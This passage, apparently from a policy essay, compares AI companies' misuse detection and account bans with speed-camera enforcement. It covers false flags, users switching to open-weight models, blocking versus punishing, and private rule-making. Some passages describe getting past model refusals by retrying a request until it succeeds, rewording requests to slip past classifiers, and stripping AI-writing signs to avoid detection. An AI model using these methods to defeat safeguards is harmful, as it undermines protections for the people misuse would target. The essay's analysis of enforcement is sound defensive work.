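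A detector's real error rate is also hard to know. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial tool that screens text for harmful content. In three categories the tool flagged no harmless English texts, but the test had fewer than 120 of them in each category, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%. At that rate only one flag in five would be correct, a figure that seems to assume about one text in a hundred is harmful. In the invented example, where one in 100,000 is harmful, a 3.2% rate would produce 3.2 million false flags. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to screen several thousand harmless texts without a false flag.

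The tool wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless texts in Ukrainian and 1.3% in English, though the samples were too small to establish that the rates differ. All the Ukrainian texts it wrongly flagged differed only slightly from harmful ones. A working speed camera distinguishes a car doing 30 from one doing 45 even if the cars look alike.

An AI company that can't trust its flags will either punish many innocent people or make sanctions less certain by not penalizing some of the users it flags. Because a speed camera's flags are nearly always right, results from roads probably overstate what automatic penalties could achieve against rare kinds of misuse.

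### Changing model instead of changing behaviour

Substitution seems to have been limited with speed cameras, partly because drivers who want to avoid them still have to use the roads. But a ChatGPT user can open another account, switch to another company's model or run an open-weight model at home.

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also described colleagues experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this. Another banned user, who posted pro-Russian articles about Africa,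 used ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

How much a banned user loses depends on how good the alternatives are:

**Harm a ban prevents = harm with the banned model − harm with the next best option**

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes each open model's score on a broad index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures hacking skills, and *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks both general and hacking ability.

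| Source | Ability measured | Leading open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best from the US) | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 |

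Open models' lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two groups use different tests.

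An attacker can still do serious damage with a model half a year behind the leading ones. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Switching to such a model can also save money. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

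The alternatives are not perfect, though. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI described in June 2026 could have used a Chinese model. Instead, they used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT from a country where OpenAI doesn't offer it. OpenAI says it can't tell why, but they evidently thought ChatGPT was worth the effort. Russian and Iranian propagandists also used VPNs, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). But OpenAI thought those two operations "closely resembled" complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier, so losing every AI model might only have slowed them down.

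Enforcement works better when it takes away something the offender can't easily replace. An account linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, once used one ChatGPT prompt to write seven tweets, six of which appeared on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Closing the large X account would probably have hurt the operation more than closing the ChatGPT account, because an audience takes years to build and another chatbot can write a tweet in seconds.

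The campaign against Takaichi had similar trouble. It reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, and the posts OpenAI found had attracted almost no attention. Drivers cannot easily replace the road, so a fine for misusing it is difficult to escape. Access to a chatbot is much easier to replace, which makes detection and bans less effective at AI companies than the road studies suggest.

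### A few offenders who cause most of the harm

Speed cameras save lives largely by getting many drivers to slow down a little, so it is reasonable to judge them by their average effect. But an average can be very misleading when a few people cause most of the harm.

OpenAI's scam cases suggest that a small group can harm many people. The network that targeted Indonesian men consisted of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, and it was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second Cambodian network that may also have interacted with hundreds of targets. Both estimates are based on the scammers' own messages, which OpenAI couldn't verify.

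In an invented example, 1,000 people misuse a model. Of these, 990 do $10 of harm each and ten do $10,000 each, for a total of $109,900. The company can either warn everyone or investigate the worst offenders:

| Invented response | Fall in number of offenders | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings stop half of the casual offenders | 49.5% | 4.5% |
| Investigators permanently stop five of the ten worst | 0.5% | 45.5% |

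A study that counted offenders would call the warnings a triumph and barely notice the investigation.

Roads have some of this problem too, as Washington's most extreme speeders show, but other drivers still account for most of that city's fatal crashes. Some AI misuse is also spread across many users. Anyone on X could ask Grok to undress a stranger in a photo, so warnings and small penalties for ordinary users might have prevented a lot of harm there. The results from roads and Facebook are therefore a better guide to that kind of misuse than to organised fraud.

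Organised fraud also weakens deterrence theory's assumption that offenders are free to stop. Users in the second Cambodian network kept records of workers' debts, pay deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, so the person typing may have been a victim of trafficking. In Říčany, tickets for company cars went to the employer, so the driver might never have heard about them. In a scam compound, the worker would see a warning on the screen, but the boss decides whether the scam continues.

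Closing the accounts may still interrupt the fraud, and the investigation can also help. OpenAI began investigating the second network after a tip from WhatsApp, then passed information to other companies and the authorities. For this kind of harm, finding the group and cutting off its other resources probably matters more than flagging more of its messages.

### What offenders know about enforcement

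New York tells drivers nearly everything about how its cameras lead to fines. Drivers in Říčany didn't know the cutoff for tickets, but even they knew they wouldn't get one if they kept to the speed limit. AI companies publish their rules but reveal much less about how their software applies them or how likely a penalty is.

That makes it harder for ordinary users to learn what to avoid. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), a critical essay on AI moderation, examines DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, as it was in 2022. Users discussing its warnings online seemed to assume that OpenAI had a list of forbidden words, but the essay's experiments suggested that another AI judged the requests. Someone who believes in a word list will change the word and keep the idea. Users also had to learn the penalties from experience. Getting tens of warnings in as many minutes seemed sure to lose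 someone their account, but users could not look up the limit.

Secrecy is more useful against people who study enforcement to evade it. The Chinese social media team in OpenAI's June report had analysed Facebook's groups, advertising tools, recommendations and reporting system. It planned to give its accounts believable everyday personalities and keep their activity separate so Facebook wouldn't notice the accounts were working together.

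Signs of AI use quickly become less useful for detection once everyone knows about them. Many readers treat frequent em-dashes as evidence of AI writing, so some propagandists asked ChatGPT to leave them out. OpenAI found a propaganda article on a Ghanaian news site from which someone had removed the dashes after ChatGPT wrote it, leaving garbled sentences.

A driver who knows how a speed camera works still can't disguise the car's speed, and has to slow down, at least near the camera, or hide the number plate. A user who knows what a classifier detects may be able to reword a harmful request so that it seems innocent. Publicizing how detection works is therefore riskier for AI companies than for cities.

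A company could publish its rules, the penalties and how often violations lead to each one, while keeping secret the signals its software uses. Říčany's system worked somewhat like this, with a public speed limit and a secret cutoff for enforcement. If a company doesn't publish the penalty figures, users have to guess how likely a sanction is, and many casual offenders may guess too low.

### Blocking a request instead of punishing the user

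The best argument that detection can work without sanctions is that an AI company can use it to stop the harmful act. A speed camera photographs a car that is already speeding, while an AI model can refuse to write a scam letter or generate a harmful image, much as a speed limiter stops a car from going faster.

Blocking avoids several steps at which punishment can fail. It works even if the company doesn't know who the user is and the user doesn't fear a penalty. A refusal works as well on someone using a stolen API key as on a paying customer. Blocking also applies to every user, whereas New York plans to require speed limiters only for its worst repeat offenders.

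Mistakes are cheaper too. In the earlier example the software produced about 105 false flags for every true one. Suppose that wrongly blocking a request costs an innocent user $1 in annoyance and wrongly banning an account costs $200:

**Cost of blocking every flag = 105 × $1 = $105 per harmful conversation stopped**

**Cost of banning every flag = 105 × $200 = $21,000 per harmful conversation stopped**

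Blocking every flagged request is worthwhile if a typical harmful conversation would do more than $105 of damage, but banning every flagged user is justified only if the damage would be far greater. A company can therefore block requests on suspicion and penalize users only after a person has checked the case.

A block can also be partial. One user asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring "harmful" posts by "key persons" on social media. OpenAI says the model gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

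But a refusal on its own costs the user almost nothing, so a determined person can simply try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

**3 attempts: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%**

**20 attempts: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%**

Suspending the user after three attempts would keep the chance of success low, at least until the user found another account. Blocking and punishment are therefore partly complementary, because a sanction limits how often someone can test the block. AISI's testers faced no penalty when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused their hacking tasks, and they got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

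Blocking also fails in other cases. It does little against requests that look harmless, such as translation, which was the most common use of ChatGPT in a scam where fake law firms offered to recover fraud victims' money. A user who is refused may go elsewhere, as apparently happened in the campaign against Takaichi. If the danger lies outside the chat, as in Tumbler Ridge, refusing to discuss violence does nothing about the person or the guns. And once a developer has released an open-weight model, users can often remove its safeguards.

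Even so, the road evidence understates what detection alone can do at an AI company, because the company can block the requests it detects. When Facebook hid comments without a warning, the people who wrote them didn't change their behaviour, but fewer people saw the comments. Blocking a harmful request can likewise prevent harm without changing the user's behaviour. To measure this effect, a company should track how many harmful requests succeed and what damage follows, since the number of attempts may not fall even if harm does.

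### Public law and private contract

New York's speed camera rules are public law, whereas a usage policy is part of a private contract.

| | New York speed camera | AI company's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | State legislature | The company |
| Penalty | $50, fixed by the programme's rules | Chosen by the company, from a warning to a ban |
| First appeal | Administrative judge | The company |
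| How people can change the rules | Vote or lobby | Complain or use another product |
| Reach | Weak over drivers from other states | Every account, in any country |

*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* objects strongly to this arrangement. Under the 2022 terms for DALL·E, OpenAI owned the images users generated and let users use them only while they followed its rules. A user who broke the content policy could therefore lose the right to use earlier images as well as their account. OpenAI also invited users to report suspected violations, which the essay compares to the use of informants in "the worst modern autocracies".

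That comparison goes too far. OpenAI can't imprison anyone, and an unhappy customer can leave more easily than a citizen of a dictatorship can. Websites also commonly ask users to report abuse. The complaint about the images is stronger, because the company wrote the rule, decided whether someone had broken it and could take away work the user had already made.

How far norms encourage compliance probably depends on the rule. Most people already accept that making child abuse material is wrong, and the law forbids it too. However, a student in China who uses Claude for homework may feel no obligation to respect Anthropic's list of supported countries. The UN diplomats showed that norms can restrain people even without a penalty, but a company can't expect much help from norms when users regard its rule as a business decision.

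Public control can weaken enforcement. Houston's voters, Ontario's government and Fresno's council all stopped automatic fines that many people disliked, and speeding rose in Toronto after Ontario's decision. AI companies don't face such votes, so they can keep an unpopular system running for longer. They can also enforce their rules across borders more easily than a government can. Washington, D.C., has trouble collecting fines from Maryland drivers, while OpenAI could close the accounts of a scam network in Cambodia without asking a court. Its contract with users allows this, but closing an account is only a mild penalty.

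The lack of an independent check matters most when someone manipulates the system. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and filing thousands of reports against his replies to trigger X's automated enforcement. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, though OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the reports were the reason. Other fake reports apparently included AI-generated screenshots as evidence.

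Private chatbot conversations are harder to target with false reports because strangers can't see them. But AI companies also act on outside tips, which could be false. Acting on tips would be safer if someone independent of the original decision checked the evidence and let the user respond to it before a ban became permanent. Such reviews would take time, so a company would still need to block dangerous requests in the meantime.
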